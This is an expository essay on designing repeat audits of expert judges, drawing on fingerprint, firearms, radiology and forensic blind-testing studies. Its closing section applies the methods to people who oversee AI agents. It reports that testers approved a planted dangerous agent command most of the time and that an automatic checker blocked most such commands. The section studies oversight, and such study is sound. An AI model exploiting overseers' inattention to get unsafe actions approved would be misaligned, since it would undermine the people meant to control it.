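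A large set makes repeats harder to recognize, but a long session may change how the judge reads, so the investigator can divide the set into several short sessions. About 40 cases at a time seems reasonable for breast images. In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, 23 readers blinked for longer as they worked through 40 three-dimensional mammograms, but their accuracy did not change significantly. *Take a break* compared 45 readers with and without a pause in a session of the same length and also found no significant difference in accuracy.

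Both showings should also take place at a similar time of day. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees read 60 bone examinations before work and again after a day of reading. Their accuracy was at least 4 percent lower after work.

### Old images at reading centers

Some long medical studies send all their images to a central reading center, which must keep its grading standards the same for decades. If graders gradually became stricter, patients would seem to be getting sicker. The Wisconsin center that grades retinal photographs for a diabetes study therefore rereads 100 pairs of old photographs every year, chosen to cover the full range of eye damage.

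In the 2013 check for drift, which covered 156 gradings, 66 percent of the new grades matched the old ones exactly. Another 26 percent or so differed by one level, and 94.9 percent in all were within two levels. The weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.80. The 66 percent exact agreement was normal for the center. *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems* gives the center's historical range as about 50 to 70 percent.

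These figures show that the center was about as consistent as before, but they do not rule out drift, because they leave out the direction of the changes. About 53 of the 156 grades changed, and exact agreement would be 66 percent whether those changes split evenly between higher and lower grades or 35 to 18.

The figures also may not describe the consistency of individual graders. Two people normally grade each eye independently, and a third settles any serious disagreement. Lorenzi and colleagues call the rereading blinded, but they do not say whether the same people graded the photographs both times or whether the center mixed the old photographs with new ones.

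The study's coordinating office selected the photographs for regrading, so the center did not choose its own test cases. This is safer than the procedure in *The prevalence and 6-year incidence of myopic tessellation*, where a grader randomly picked 200 eyes and graded them twice, two weeks apart. The gradings were masked, but the grader must have known that a test was under way.

The diabetes study also has a center that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). At least once every three months, its staff code a library of recordings that senior specialists have already checked. Comparing the staff's codes with the specialists' answers shows the direction of any errors, which agreement alone does not. But the staff become more familiar with a fixed library each time they use it, and after five years of quarterly tests, a coder could have seen the same recording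 twenty times. Drawing different old cases for each test would reduce this problem, but the investigator would then have to allow for some sets being harder than others.

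## Unannounced retests in forensic science

The staff who code the diabetes study's library of electrocardiograms know they are being tested, and after a few rounds they presumably know the recordings are repeats. Forensic scientists have tried to keep examiners from knowing such things. Researchers may recruit examiners openly but not tell them that cases will be repeated. A few laboratories also hide the test itself by mixing test cases into examiners' ordinary work.

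A judge who doesn't expect repeats has no reason to look for them, or to worry about contradicting herself.

### The fingerprint retest

Examiners in the fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues knew they were being tested but weren't told that cases were repeated. They first saw a latent print, one left by accident at a crime scene, for example, and decided whether it was clear enough to use. If it was, they compared it with a reference print from a known person. They could identify the two prints as coming from the same finger, exclude that possibility, or call the comparison inconclusive.

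In the first test, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. About seven months later, 72 of them each judged 25 of their old pairs again. Nobody told them how the researchers had chosen the pairs. They had received no results from the first test, so they could not have learned from a mistake or felt a need to defend a verdict. The examiners had consented in writing to take part, and most had volunteered.

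The disguise's one weakness was that all 25 pairs were repeats. The researchers do not report asking whether anyone noticed.

The table shows what happened to each kind of verdict on retest. "No conclusion" covers inconclusive comparisons, prints the examiner considered unusable, and a few tentative identifications from prints the examiner had rated too poor for a full identification.

| First verdict | Repeats | Same verdict again | Changed verdicts |
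|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identification | 265 | 89.1% | 20 to no conclusion, 9 to exclusion |
| Correct exclusion | 470 | 90.6% | 44 to no conclusion |
| No conclusion (same finger) | 527 | 90.9% | 33 to identification, 15 to exclusion |
| No conclusion (different fingers) | 175 | 73.1% | 47 to exclusion |
| False exclusion | 226 | 30.1% | 111 to no conclusion, 47 to identification |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower figure for exclusions, 90.1 percent. Examiners made six false identifications in the first test. Four of the misidentified pairs each went back to the examiner who had made the mistake, and no one repeated it. Four cases are too few to establish how often such mistakes recur, but they suggest that false identifications are more often lapses than settled opinions.

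Examiners rarely reversed a conclusion outright. Most of their changes were about whether they could see enough to reach a conclusion, and most came on hard comparisons. They repeated 92 percent of the identifications they had rated moderately difficult or easier, but only 69 percent of those they had rated difficult.

Examiners disagreed with one another somewhat more often than with themselves. On pairs of prints from different fingers, they contradicted their own earlier verdicts about 70 percent as often as they contradicted another examiner's. Much of the apparent disagreement between two examiners is therefore inconsistency that each would show when judging the same pair twice.

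### Choosing repeats by their first verdict

Ulery and colleagues chose the 25 pairs only partly at random. They included every earlier false identification and up to five false exclusions per examiner to test whether examiners repeat their mistakes. Otherwise, most examiners would have seen few of their own errors again.

This kind of selection can create the appearance of drift. Among the pairs of matching prints in the main analysis, 226 had received a false exclusion the first time. On the retest, examiners repeated 68 of these errors and made 24 new ones on other pairs, for a total of 92. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of false exclusions once they corrected for the unusual mix of pairs, but an auditor who ignored how they had chosen the pairs would conclude that false exclusions had fallen by 59 percent.

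The apparent improvement arises because some mistakes are lapses or close calls that happened to go the wrong way, and judges seldom repeat them. The same problem arises when an auditor re-presents only the actions that an overseer rejected. The auditor can then find changes toward approval but none toward rejection, however steady the overseer's standard is.

Choosing every retest case at random would be wasteful, since most cases are too clear to produce any changes. A better method is to choose cases on which other judges disagreed. In the first test, examiners agreed unanimously on whether 107 of the latent prints were usable for identification. In the retest, at least one examiner changed that verdict on only three of them. Where the examiners had not been unanimous, at least one changed a verdict on nearly half of the prints. A test for drift will therefore find many more changes among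 disputed cases. Choosing these cases doesn't favor changes in either direction, as long as the judge's own first verdict plays no part in the selection.

Retesting a judge on disputed cases makes her look less consistent than she is in everyday work. Examiners repeated 83.3 percent of their verdicts on the disputed prints, compared with 89.7 percent on all the prints. An auditor who uses such cases should report which way the verdicts changed and not present the agreement rate as typical.

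### Drift in what counts as a usable print

The table below shows examiners' verdicts on whether a latent print was usable. These verdicts are a better test for drift because the researchers drew the pairs at random, except that they left out the earlier errors. Examiners could call a print usable for identification, usable only to exclude someone, or of no value.

| First test | Retest: no value | Retest: exclusion only | Retest: identification | Total |
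|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value | 249 | 34 | 10 | 293 |
| Exclusion only | 38 | 137 | 75 | 250 |
| Identification | 8 | 51 | 801 | 860 |
| Total | 295 | 222 | 886 | 1,403 |

Examiners changed 85 verdicts to "usable for identification" and 59 away from it. The number of prints they considered good enough to identify someone rose from 860 to 886, which raised the share by about two percentage points.

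McNemar's test shows whether this imbalance could easily be due to chance. With 144 random changes, one would expect 72 in each direction, give or take about 6. The observed 85 is 13 more than expected, or a little over two standard deviations. The usual formula uses only the two counts of changed verdicts:

(85 − 59)² / (85 + 59) = 676 / 144 ≈ 4.7

Values above 3.84 are significant at the conventional 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce a value of 4.7 or more about once in 30 trials. The examiners therefore seem to have become slightly more willing to call a print usable for identification.

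The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the test treats the 144 changes as independent. They came from 72 examiners and involved 94 prints. If one examiner loosened her standard, several of her verdicts may have changed for the same reason. Suppose each examiner had made exactly two of the changes. If an examiner's two changes went in the same direction 62 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent expected by chance, the overall shift would no longer be significant. An investigator with the individual data could avoid this problem by calculating each examiner's net shift and testing whether the average of the 72 shifts differs from zero.

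The result also depends on which boundary between categories is tested. Examiners changed 44 verdicts from "no value" to "some value" and 46 the other way, which is nearly balanced. Any drift was confined to the boundary between prints that can identify a person and prints that can only exclude one. Many examiners do not use the exclusion-only category at work, so they may simply have grown more used to it. An investigator should decide which boundary to test before looking at the counts.

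A retest of 25 cases can provide some information about a group of 72 examiners but very little about any one of them, so these results don't identify which examiners changed. Each examiner contributed about 19 of the verdicts in the table and changed two of them on average. McNemar's test requires at least six changes to reach the 5 percent level, even if they all go in the same direction. An examiner who changes a tenth of her verdicts would have to judge about 60 repeats to produce six changes, and they would rarely all go the same way.

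### Retests after days and after months

On 900 occasions in the first test, an examiner saw the same latent print twice, typically about a week apart. Examiners made the same decision about whether the print was usable for identification 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.7 percent in the retest seven months later. With all three categories, agreement was 88.8 percent within the first test and 84.6 percent in the retest.

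Even a large amount of copying from memory would raise examiners' agreement with themselves only a little, so the 2.5-point difference does not show that memory hardly matters, even if memory caused all of it. If examiners would agree with themselves 89.7 percent of the time with no memory of the prints, they would have to copy about 24 percent of their earlier verdicts to reach 92.2 percent. The estimate of the difference is also imprecise. The p-value that Ulery and colleagues report (0.026, one-sided) implies a true difference of anywhere from about zero to five points, which would correspond to copying between none and about half of the verdicts.

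The difference may also be unrelated to memory. After seven months, 85 decisions had changed toward "usable for identification" and 59 had changed in the other direction. If there had been 59 changes in each direction, agreement would have been 91.6 percent, so this small drift could account for most of the gap in agreement between retests after days and retests after months. The researchers also did not randomly assign prints to the short or long interval, so one set may have been harder than the other.

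The comparison could also understate the effect of memory, because some examiners may still have remembered prints after seven months.

### Keeping the surrounding information the same

A judge can also change her verdict because of what she knows about the case. In experiments published in 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues gave fingerprint examiners prints from the examiners' own past cases, this time with misleading information about the case. In one of the papers, they concluded that such information makes experts vulnerable to mistaken identifications. Ulery and colleagues add that examiners in earlier research changed their decisions both with and without biasing information, so a changed verdict alone is not evidence of bias.

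Dror had to change the context because he wanted to measure its influence, but an investigator who wants to measure drift has to keep it the same. Suppose an examiner first judges a set of prints with notes in the files saying that the suspects have confessed, and the notes lead her to declare ten more matches per hundred comparisons than she otherwise would. If the investigator removes the notes to disguise the repeats, her matches will fall by ten per hundred and she will seem to have become stricter, although her standard has not changed.

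As with archived pathology cases, contextual bias is a particular risk when the first verdict comes from ordinary work, because the examiner may have talked to a detective or seen other evidence. Ulery and colleagues had examiners judge the prints in the same software both times, under conditions meant to keep out such influences. They considered contextual bias unlikely to explain much of the inconsistency they found.

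A laboratory can reduce the problem in everyday work by separating examiners from the people who send them evidence. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article on forensic testing in Houston, describes a system in which case managers deal with the police and pass requests to the analysts. This separation removes one source of bias and makes secret tests possible, because an analyst who could discuss cases with the investigating officer would soon learn which ones were fake.

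### Retests with bullets and cartridge cases

The consistency of firearms examiners, who compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases, is more controversial. The investigators in Ames II, a publicly funded study, reported that examiners were highly consistent. *A call for open science in forensics* disputes this, arguing that examiners were poor at reaching the same conclusion when given the same items again. It also criticizes the refusal to give outsiders unrestricted access to the individual data, which would help settle the matter.

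Firearms examiners can be inconsistent and still have the low error rates that studies usually report. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons, and the estimated rate of false identifications was below 1 percent for both bullets and cartridge cases. But such studies often do not count "inconclusive" as an error. An examiner might look at 100 matching pairs twice, each time identifying a random 70 and calling the other 30 inconclusive. She would make no errors under this scoring, but she would give the same verdict both times on only about 58 pairs.

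Using a second bullet from the same gun in a retest, unlike reusing a digital image, also changes the case, because the gun may mark one bullet clearly and the other hardly at all. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports that someone who bought two sets of the same commercial test for a laboratory found enough marks for a definite conclusion on the bullets in one set but not on those in the other, although they came from the same guns. An examiner who identified a bullet from the well-marked set and called one from the other set inconclusive might have judged both correctly.

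An investigator therefore has to keep the original bullet or make a very accurate copy. The same article mentions plastic casts that reproduce a cartridge case almost exactly, which would let many examiners judge identical items without wearing out the original. The casts would have to be used in both rounds, because a change from metal to plastic might itself affect the verdict.

### Secret test cases in Houston

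An examiner who knows she is in a study may behave differently from usual, even if she doesn't know that the cases are old. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both announced test samples and samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories made more false positive and more false negative errors on the disguised samples.

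The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has put disguised test cases into its analysts' work since 2015. The analysts know the program exists, but not which cases belong to it. The test cases are mostly new ones with known answers, not repeats, so they measure accuracy rather than consistency. But hiding repeats in a judge's ordinary work poses many of the same practical problems.

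A separate quality division prepares most of the cases. For a mock drunk-driving case, its staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the supplier's label and pack the tubes in the kit that police officers use. They make up a driver and a license number, but take the incident number from the police department's records system. For most other kinds of evidence, a police officer has to request the analysis, so several officers have agreed to let the center use their names. The staff tell the officer about each request in case an analyst calls with a question.

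Fingerprints are harder to fake, because an analyst may search for them in a database. The center obtained permission to enter five sets of staff members' prints in the local database under false names. The staff invent only burglaries and other nonviolent property crimes, because the laboratory would also search prints from more serious cases in state and national databases, which list the same prints under the staff members' real names. An auditor who puts old cases into a live system needs similar safeguards, or someone may act on the second verdict as if it were real.

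By 2018, the center aimed for mock cases to equal about 5 percent of each section's monthly output, concealing each one among roughly twenty real cases.

### How often analysts spot a test case

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, analysts completed 861 mock cases that they could in principle have spotted, and they spotted 51, or about 6 percent. (The published total of 901 includes 40 cases in which a second firearms examiner knowingly checked a colleague's work without seeing the colleague's conclusion.)

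| Section | Mock cases completed | Spotted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Analysts probably suspected more mock cases than they reported. The center gives them a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a mock case, fines them a dollar for flagging a real one, and requires them to explain their reasons. Someone with only a vague suspicion might keep quiet. Hundl and colleagues do not report how many real cases analysts mistook for tests, so the number of lucky guesses among the 51 is unknown.

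A firearms examiner who was test-firing a gun thought it "smelled familiar" and correctly concluded that the case was a test, although she had never examined that gun before.

Most of the other giveaways had little to do with memory. Analysts noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Several blood kits with consecutive incident numbers arrived together. An analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold one. In another case, the custody record showed that the quality division had collected the evidence. Two drug analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample and noticed that their results were almost identical.

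In the firearms section, examiners recognized guns from the laboratory's own reference collection, which the center had used to fire test bullets, so the center now also uses guns that the police are about to destroy.

Reusing real cases would avoid some of these mistakes, because the form already has a police officer's handwriting and the crowbar has fingerprints in natural places. But old evidence may have broken seals or a custody record that shows an earlier visit to the laboratory. Judges who work side by side can also discover a repeat by comparing notes, especially if an investigator gives several of them the same case in the same week.

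Old evidence may have changed since it was first examined, so an investigator should check it before concluding that a judge has changed her mind. The Houston staff once resubmitted a cigarette dipped in the drug PCP, and the second time there was too little of the drug left to detect. If they had been measuring consistency, they might have blamed the analyst for a change in the sample. They had a similar problem when they accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine and the analyst correctly reported the methamphetamine.

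Keeping track of disguised evidence is another problem. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe how the center marks bullets with ultraviolet ink, which examiners cannot see at work, to record which gun fired them. Nobody could establish the right answer for 12 comparisons because staff had forgotten to mark the bullets or the ink had rubbed off.

Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a program needs at least two full-time staff, although most of the materials cost little. The main exception is toxicology, where the first 400 tubes of blood cost about $16,000. Repeats should be cheaper to prepare because the cases already exist.

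### How examiners behave when they spot a test

The firearms results suggest why it matters whether the disguise works. Neuman and colleagues report 51 mock cases completed by mid-2021, with 558 usable determinations. The examiners never declared a match between items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 comparisons where the true answer was either a match or a non-match. The center had deliberately included difficult evidence, so inconclusive answers were probably more common than in real cases.

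In a later analysis of the Houston data, reported in 2025, the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and his colleagues found that examiners were 43.5 percent more likely to call a comparison inconclusive when they had spotted the test, according to *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), an article in the online science magazine Undark. An examiner who suspects a test has a motive to do this, because an inconclusive answer cannot be marked as a false match.

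Other researchers dispute the finding, saying that problems with the data prevent firm conclusions, and the journal that published the analysis has opened an investigation into concerns about it. Only three of the laboratory's eleven examiners had worked out which samples were tests, and one case can contain dozens of comparisons, so a few cautious examiners or a few badly damaged bullets could produce much of the difference. Discovery of a test was also not randomly assigned, so the cases examiners spotted may have differed from the rest in other ways.

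If the effect is real, it could be mistaken for drift in a repeat study. In a 2022 survey that Undark mentions, firearms examiners said they call about 20 percent of their ordinary cases inconclusive. A 43.5 percent increase would raise that to about 29 percent. Suppose an investigator shows an examiner 100 cases that she already judged during normal work. If she realizes that they are all part of a test, she might give nine more inconclusive answers than before, even though her standard in ordinary work has not changed. If she spots only 6 of the 100, about the overall rate in Houston, she would give on average only half an extra inconclusive answer.

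## Testing whether judges recognized the repeats

The Houston laboratory has some idea of how often analysts recognize its disguised tests, because they report the ones they spot. Researchers who re-present cases, like the team that tested the Aperio scanner, often don't report how often judges recognized the repeats.

An investigator who wants to know whether judges recognized the repeats has to test it in the study itself, because judges can recognize a case even after a long wait or a careful disguise. Relying on a recognition rate from another experiment is risky, since published rates range from no better than guessing to clearly better, depending on the images, the interval and the readers.

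### The old-or-new question

The direct test is to ask the judge, for each case in the second set, whether she has seen it before. As in the memory experiments, the set must include foils. Fillers that are new to the judge and look like the repeats can serve as foils, so the test may not need extra cases.

The best design randomizes which cases each judge sees twice. Half the judges can start with set A and half with set B, and all of them then see both sets in the second session. Each case is a repeat for one group and a foil for the other, so a case that looks familiar to everybody raises hits and false alarms equally.

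The question also needs to specify where the judge saw the case. Peng and colleagues asked doctors, "Have you ever reviewed this chest radiograph before?" Their films came from a published reference set, and they had excluded 18 doctors from the main experiment for having already seen that set. A doctor who had seen a film in a journal could truthfully have said yes even if she had forgotten the study's first e-mail. Fink and colleagues avoided this problem by asking whether readers remembered the patient from the first phase.

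An investigator can also ask for details. Fink and colleagues asked readers for the patient's invented name and the case's position in the first series. Some correct answers will be luck, though. Readers named a position for 18 of the repeats they recognized and got three right, while guessing among ten positions would produce about two. In a study of consistency, the most useful detail to ask for is the earlier verdict, because a judge who doesn't recall it can't deliberately copy it. But a correct answer is weak evidence that she remembers it, because she can often work out her earlier verdict by looking at the film again.

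### When to ask

Asking the judge after every verdict whether she recognized the case gives the most detail, because the investigator can compare each answer with the verdict. But the first question reveals that some cases are repeated, which may change how she reads the rest. The software should at least lock each verdict before the question appears.

If the investigator waits until the end of the session to ask which cases seemed familiar, the questions cannot affect the verdicts. Bertram and colleagues suggest a concluding questionnaire to collect pathologists' feedback on a new digital system, and a question about familiar cases would barely lengthen it. But someone who has just read 80 films can seldom say which of them seemed familiar. Showing her the films again doesn't solve this, because she has now seen all of them that day and has to work out whether a film is familiar from an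 earlier session or from an hour ago.

Peng and colleagues avoided both problems by testing memory in a separate group. The 286 doctors in the main experiment were never asked what they remembered, so the question could not have influenced their diagnoses. But this method requires more experts, and they must have had the same experience of the cases as the main group. Peng's separate group had not. The method also gives only an average, so it cannot show which judge in the main study remembered which case.

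A compromise is to ask the old-or-new question only in the last part of the session. If the second session has 80 cases in random order, the judge can read the first 60 without interruption and answer the question after each of the last 20, so that it can influence only those 20 verdicts. About ten repeats and ten foils are too few to tell much about one judge, but 20 judges would provide about 200 answers for repeats and 200 for foils. Judges who have answered the question will expect repeats in later rounds, so an investigator who plans several rounds may prefer to question only a few judges in each.

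### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose a judge sees 40 repeats and 40 foils. She calls 24 of the repeats "seen", a hit rate of 0.60, and 14 of the foils "seen", a false-alarm rate of 0.35.

The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") combines the two rates. It rests on the idea that every case produces some feeling of familiarity, which varies from case to case along a bell curve. Repeats feel more familiar than foils on average, but the two curves overlap. The judge says "seen" whenever the feeling exceeds a threshold of her own, and d′ is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it:

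d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.35) = 0.25 − (−0.39) ≈ 0.64

A d′ of 0 means a judge cannot tell repeats from foils. The published rates give a d′ of about 0.83 in Fink's experiment, a day or more after the first reading, and 0.10 in Peng's, after two months.

Unlike the hit rate, d′ separates memory from caution. If the same judge said "seen" only when she was fairly sure, her false-alarm rate might fall to 0.10. With d′ still 0.64, her hit rate would then be about 0.26. Someone who looked only at hits would conclude that she had forgotten more than half of what she previously remembered, although her memory had not changed.

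A test of memory compares hits (old cases called old) with false alarms (new cases called old). Peng and colleagues instead compared the rates of correct answers. Doctors correctly classified 55.2 percent of the old films and 48.6 percent of the new ones, and the difference was not significant. This comparison shows whether people lean toward "yes". Doctors with perfect memories would also have shown no difference, because they would have classified 100 percent of both correctly. Hits and false alarms were also close in Peng's test, so the conclusion still holds.

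A short test can make d′ impossible to calculate, because a rate of 0 or 1 has no finite z-score. At least a quarter of Fink's readers raised no false alarms on their six foils. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, a psychology experiment, calculated d′ only for participants with both hits and false alarms. In a repeat study, that rule could exclude the judges with the clearest memories. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of repeats and foils. A judge with 10 hits on 40 repeats and no false alarms on 40 foils would then have a d′ of about 1.6.

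Small tests are also imprecise. With 40 repeats and 40 foils, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.64 runs from about 0.1 to 1.2, and with 200 of each it narrows to about 0.4 to 0.9. Both intervals are calculated as if the answers were independent, so they are somewhat too narrow when many answers come from the same judge.

Failing to find recognition is therefore weak evidence that there was none. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes psychologists relying too heavily on such null results in experiments where people search for a target on a screen, become faster when a layout recurs, and are then tested for awareness of the repetition. Vadillo and colleagues combined 67 of these experiments, none of which had found significant awareness. The pooled data showed a small but clear amount of awareness, and on average each test had only about a one in five chance of detecting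 it. An investigator who reports that judges "did not recognize the repeats" should give the confidence interval, so that readers can see how much recognition the test could have missed.

### How far copying could have raised agreement

An investigator also wants to know how many cases the judge truly recognized, because those are the ones on which she could have knowingly copied her first verdict. A simple guessing correction assumes that she either recognizes a repeat or has forgotten it completely, and that she calls forgotten repeats "seen" as often as foils. If r is the share she truly recognizes:

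hit rate = r + (1 − r) × false-alarm rate

r = (0.60 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.38

That is about 15 of the 40 repeats. The other nine that she called "seen" were probably lucky guesses.

Now suppose her two verdicts agreed on 34 of the 40 repeats, or 85 percent. In the worst case, she copied her old verdict on all 15 of the cases she recognized. Those 15 agreements would then be no evidence of how consistently she judges, and she would have agreed with herself on 19 of the other 25, or about 76 percent. The investigator can report both percentages and state the assumption behind the second. That assumption is harsh, since she would have had to recall all 15 verdicts and follow each one.

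The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of 15 recognized cases. If all 24 of her "seen" answers reflected real memories and she copied every one of those verdicts, agreement on the remaining 16 cases would be 10 out of 16, or 63 percent. The guessing correction, unlike d′, also depends on how cautious she is. If the same judge were more cautious, with a hit rate of 0.26 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the correction would give only about seven recognized cases, and the bound would rise to 27 out of 33, or 82 percent.

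The two methods give different results because they assume different things about memory. The guessing correction assumes that a judge either remembers a case or doesn't, which fits an unforgettable case like the forearm Haygood described. The d′ method assumes that familiarity comes in degrees, which is probably closer to how judges experience most chest films. If judges answer on a scale from "definitely new" to "definitely seen", the investigator can calculate the bound at several levels of confidence instead of relying on one.

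The bound also does not cover every effect of memory. Memory could have raised agreement on the other 25 cases without her noticing, and overcorrection could have lowered it on the 15 she recognized. The 76 percent figure covers only the cases she did not recognize, so it estimates her consistency on the whole set only if the recognized cases were about as hard as the rest.

### Indirect checks

An investigator can also look for signs of memory in reading time, confidence and perceived difficulty, as Brunyé and colleagues did. The table uses invented average reading times from a second session to show why each case should be a repeat for some judges and new for others.

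| | Films 1–20 | Films 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, which saw films 1–20 before | 50 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Group B, which saw films 21–40 before | 56 seconds | 54 seconds |

Group A reads old films ten seconds faster than new ones, and group B reads them two seconds faster. Films 21–40 take longer to read, which exaggerates the benefit of familiarity in group A, where they are the new films, and understates it in group B, where they are the old ones. Averaged across both groups, old films take 52 seconds and new ones 58, so having seen a film before saves about six seconds.

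These checks don't reveal to judges that some cases are repeats, and reading software can record the times automatically. They may also detect unrecognized influence, which the old-or-new question misses by definition.

Averages can miss the effects of memory if it speeds up some readings and slows others, or makes some cases seem easier and others harder. The results for repeats should then vary more than those for new cases, so the investigator should compare the spread too. Confidence ratings cannot rise much if judges already give nearly every case the top rating, as experts reading routine films may.

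None of the three measures shows whether the verdict itself changed. Repeating a few cases after only a day or two would at least show whether the measures respond to memory in that group of judges.

### Leaving out the recognized cases

Deleting the repeats a judge recognized can change her measured agreement with herself. Suppose the judge in the example agreed with herself on 22 of the 24 repeats she called "seen" (92 percent) and on 12 of the 16 she called "new" (75 percent). Deleting the 24 "seen" repeats would lower her agreement from 85 to 75 percent.

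Copying would explain this, but the films she remembered may also have been easier to judge. One way to check is to compare how often other judges, who have never seen the films, agree with one another on each group. If they also agree more on the 24 she remembered, difficulty accounts for at least part of the gap.

The remaining cases may not be free of memory either. The judge's answers are an imperfect measure of what she remembers, and some films she called new may have been faintly familiar. Shanks simulated 200 people, each with a score for awareness and a score for the effect of earlier exposure on their behavior. The two scores were only moderately correlated. People with awareness scores of zero or below still showed an average effect of 64, compared with 101 for the whole group. This does not show that the exposure influenced them unconsciously, because some of them scored low only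 through measurement error, and on average the low scorers were more aware than their scores suggest. This is regression to the mean, and Shanks argues that it makes selecting people by their awareness scores unsuitable for proving unconscious influence, at least without a correction.

Excluding whole judges is unreliable for the same reason. Suppose every judge has a true hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.35, and takes a test with six repeats and six foils, as Fink's readers did. About 27 percent of them would score no more hits than false alarms. An investigator who kept only these "unaware" judges would be keeping people who remembered the cases as well as everyone else but scored worse by chance.

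Selecting data this way is still widespread in studies of subliminal perception and unconscious learning, despite years of criticism, according to *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*. In the experiment on instrumental learning, for instance, to analyze learning without awareness, the researchers removed the 16.7 percent of trials on which participants seemed aware of what they had seen. They also dropped nine participants who were aware on more than a quarter of trials, which left 27.

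It is safer to plan two analyses before seeing the data, one with the recognized cases and one without, and to report both. If agreement is 85 percent in both, copying probably had little effect, unless differences in the difficulty of the films offset it. If agreement falls from 85 to 75 percent when the recognized cases are removed, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about memory. A study of drift should also report the number of changes in each direction for both analyses, since a judge's changes might lean toward approval in one and split evenly in the other.

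### Reporting guidelines and blinding to earlier verdicts

Researchers can follow the main guidelines for this kind of study, the 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), without testing whether judges recognized the repeats. According to the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021), researchers should state whether the ratings were independent and describe how judges rated the cases, including the interval between repeated measurements, the clinical information available and the blinding. None of the 15 items concerns recognition. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* proposes additions to GRRAS, such as a definition of the reference diagnosis, but these don't cover recognition either.

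QAREL, a checklist for reviewing published studies of diagnostic reliability, comes closer because one of its 11 questions is whether raters were blinded to their own prior findings. In *The reliability of a quality appraisal tool for studies of diagnostic reliability*, Lucas, Macaskill and colleagues (2013) explain that raters might recall their first findings or might have examined the patient before the study began. Other questions cover the order of examination, the time between measurements, and extra cues such as tattoos, scars, a patient's accent or identifying features on a film.

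Lucas and colleagues tested the checklist by having three reviewers apply it to 30 studies of physical examinations. Agreement on the question about prior findings was good (kappa 0.78), but much of that agreement came from the 20 studies for which all three reviewers answered "not applicable". They were unanimous on six of the other ten. On the question about extra cues, all three answered "unclear" for 22 of the 30 studies.

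Reviewers often cannot tell from a published report whether raters were blinded to their own earlier findings. *The reliability of the ankle brachial index* reviews 15 studies of a measure that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. The question of whether raters were blinded in this way applied to nine of the studies, and the answer was "unclear" for five of those. In *Reliability and validity of physical examination tests*, a review on unstable ankles, the answer was "unclear" for two of the four studies to which the question applied. Even a "yes" may mean only that raters had no access to their old records, and they might still remember what they wrote.

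The GRRAS guidelines are now under revision. In *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) plan to review the past decade's methodological literature and produce a joint guideline with COSMIN, which sets standards for health measurements. They argue that a reporting guideline must cover whatever reviewers need to judge a study's risk of bias. By that standard, a study that repeats cases should report how many repeats and how many foils the judges called familiar, when the judges were asked, and how much agreement changes when the recognized cases are excluded.

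## Designing repeat audits for people who oversee AI

The methods described so far come from fields where experts judge images or physical evidence. Overseers of AI mostly judge text, which often tells a memorable story, and the system that produced the text may have changed since. Both facts make it harder to show an overseer the same case twice without her noticing.

### What overseers judge

Overseers do three main kinds of work. Some approve or reject actions proposed by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. Others rate a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two, and developers use the ratings to train later models. Still others read transcripts of an agent's work and flag anything that looks wrong.

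Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39 percent of the whole plans it presents.

Anthropic suspected that many users approve an AI agent's requests without reading them. It paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected the command only 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

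An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default on several of its plans in August 2026. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers were not protecting their own files. The experiment also measured whether people catch a planted danger once, not whether the same person would make the same decision again.

If automatic checks take over routine requests, human overseers will presumably see fewer and harder cases. Their approval rates would then change even if their standards did not.

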